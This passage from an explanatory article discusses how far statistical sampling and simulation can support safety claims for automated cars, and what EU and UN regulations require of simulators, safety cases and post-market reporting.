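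The two sides disagree mainly about what claim the evidence should support. Li and colleagues want to know that a system will pass a particular untested case. A statistical evaluator estimates how often the system will fail across a population of cases, but cannot identify which ones it will fail. That failure rate may be enough for an insurer, but it may not be enough for a city deciding whether cars can safely pass a particular school crossing every morning.

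Sampling also depends much more on assumptions when the profile changes. If the operator moves its cars from the suburb to the city centre, the evaluator can reweight the old results only by assuming that the cars fail left turns at the same rate in both places. This is the kind of conclusion about untested cases that Li and colleagues warn about. The safest remedy is to draw new tests from the city centre.

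The claim that a system is rational also needs evidence. If an evaluator checks 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of harder and easier tests and finds no violation of rationality, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.3 percent of all such pairs violate it. This would be useful but much weaker than the guarantee Li and colleagues have in mind. To get that guarantee, engineers would have to build rationality into a system and prove that it holds. This seems more feasible for a simple rule that decides when to merge than for a large network that drives from camera images.

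Sound sampling is enough to support a claim such as "fails fewer than one in 1,000 left turns in this city", provided the other premises hold. Sampling alone would take an impractical amount of driving to support a claim about one death in nearly 100 million miles, so an evaluator has to assume something about how cases relate to each other. Li and colleagues are right that current testing falls short for claims that strong, although assumptions other than rationality and determinacy could also help.

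### What the EU and UN rules require

EU law requires the manufacturer to show the approval authority that the car remains under safe control in conditions that the tests did not cover but that the car could meet in its permitted area of use. Manufacturers can use simulation as part of the evidence, but according to EUR-Lex, approval may not rest on simulation alone, and simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation lists.

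The regulation also sets out principles for deciding whether a simulator is credible. Several of them bear directly on non-determinism. The manufacturer must:

- characterise the variance of any model that contains random variables
- make it possible to rerun such a model deterministically
- keep every version of the simulation software that produced evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to its set-up
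- estimate numerical errors, including rounding errors, and keep them small enough not to affect the validation
- work out how uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the model itself affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

The first two requirements complement each other, since an engineer needs the variance to estimate a failure rate and an exact replay to find a fault. A simulator like CARLA, where a fixed seed does not always reproduce a run, would have trouble meeting the replay requirement. The rule for random models sets neither a maximum variance nor a minimum number of runs. The manufacturer also defines how closely simulated and physical results have to match, and must justify that choice.

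The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left these principles unchanged. It added rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h and made it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers. The earlier scheme allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year.

The United Nations rules take a similar approach by requiring a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months to object before the draft, numbered 185, counts as adopted, according to a legal notice from the United Nations (2026). Foretellix, a company that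 sells testing software, expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to its *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass and fail tests. This makes it more important to argue well from simulated results to performance on the road. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Under the paragraphs quoted by Foretellix, assessors are also to check whether simulated, track and road tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case.

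One proposal from the drafting process, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in June 2026, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Another, SAE's *ADS* (2026), concerns the tests that an authority uses to check a manufacturer's results. It makes an exception for real-world tests that nobody can repeat precisely. That reason doesn't apply to a simulated test if the simulator is repeatable, because an authority could run the test again and expect the same result.

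The EU rules also check the whole inference after cars are on sale, by requiring manufacturers to report every year and show that performance on the road is consistent with what they found before approval. In the city-centre example, the simulated results predict 15 failures in 10,000 km, so 30 would be a clear sign that at least one premise was wrong. Deaths are too rare for a quick check of this kind, because at the human rate a fleet would drive about 92 million miles for each one.
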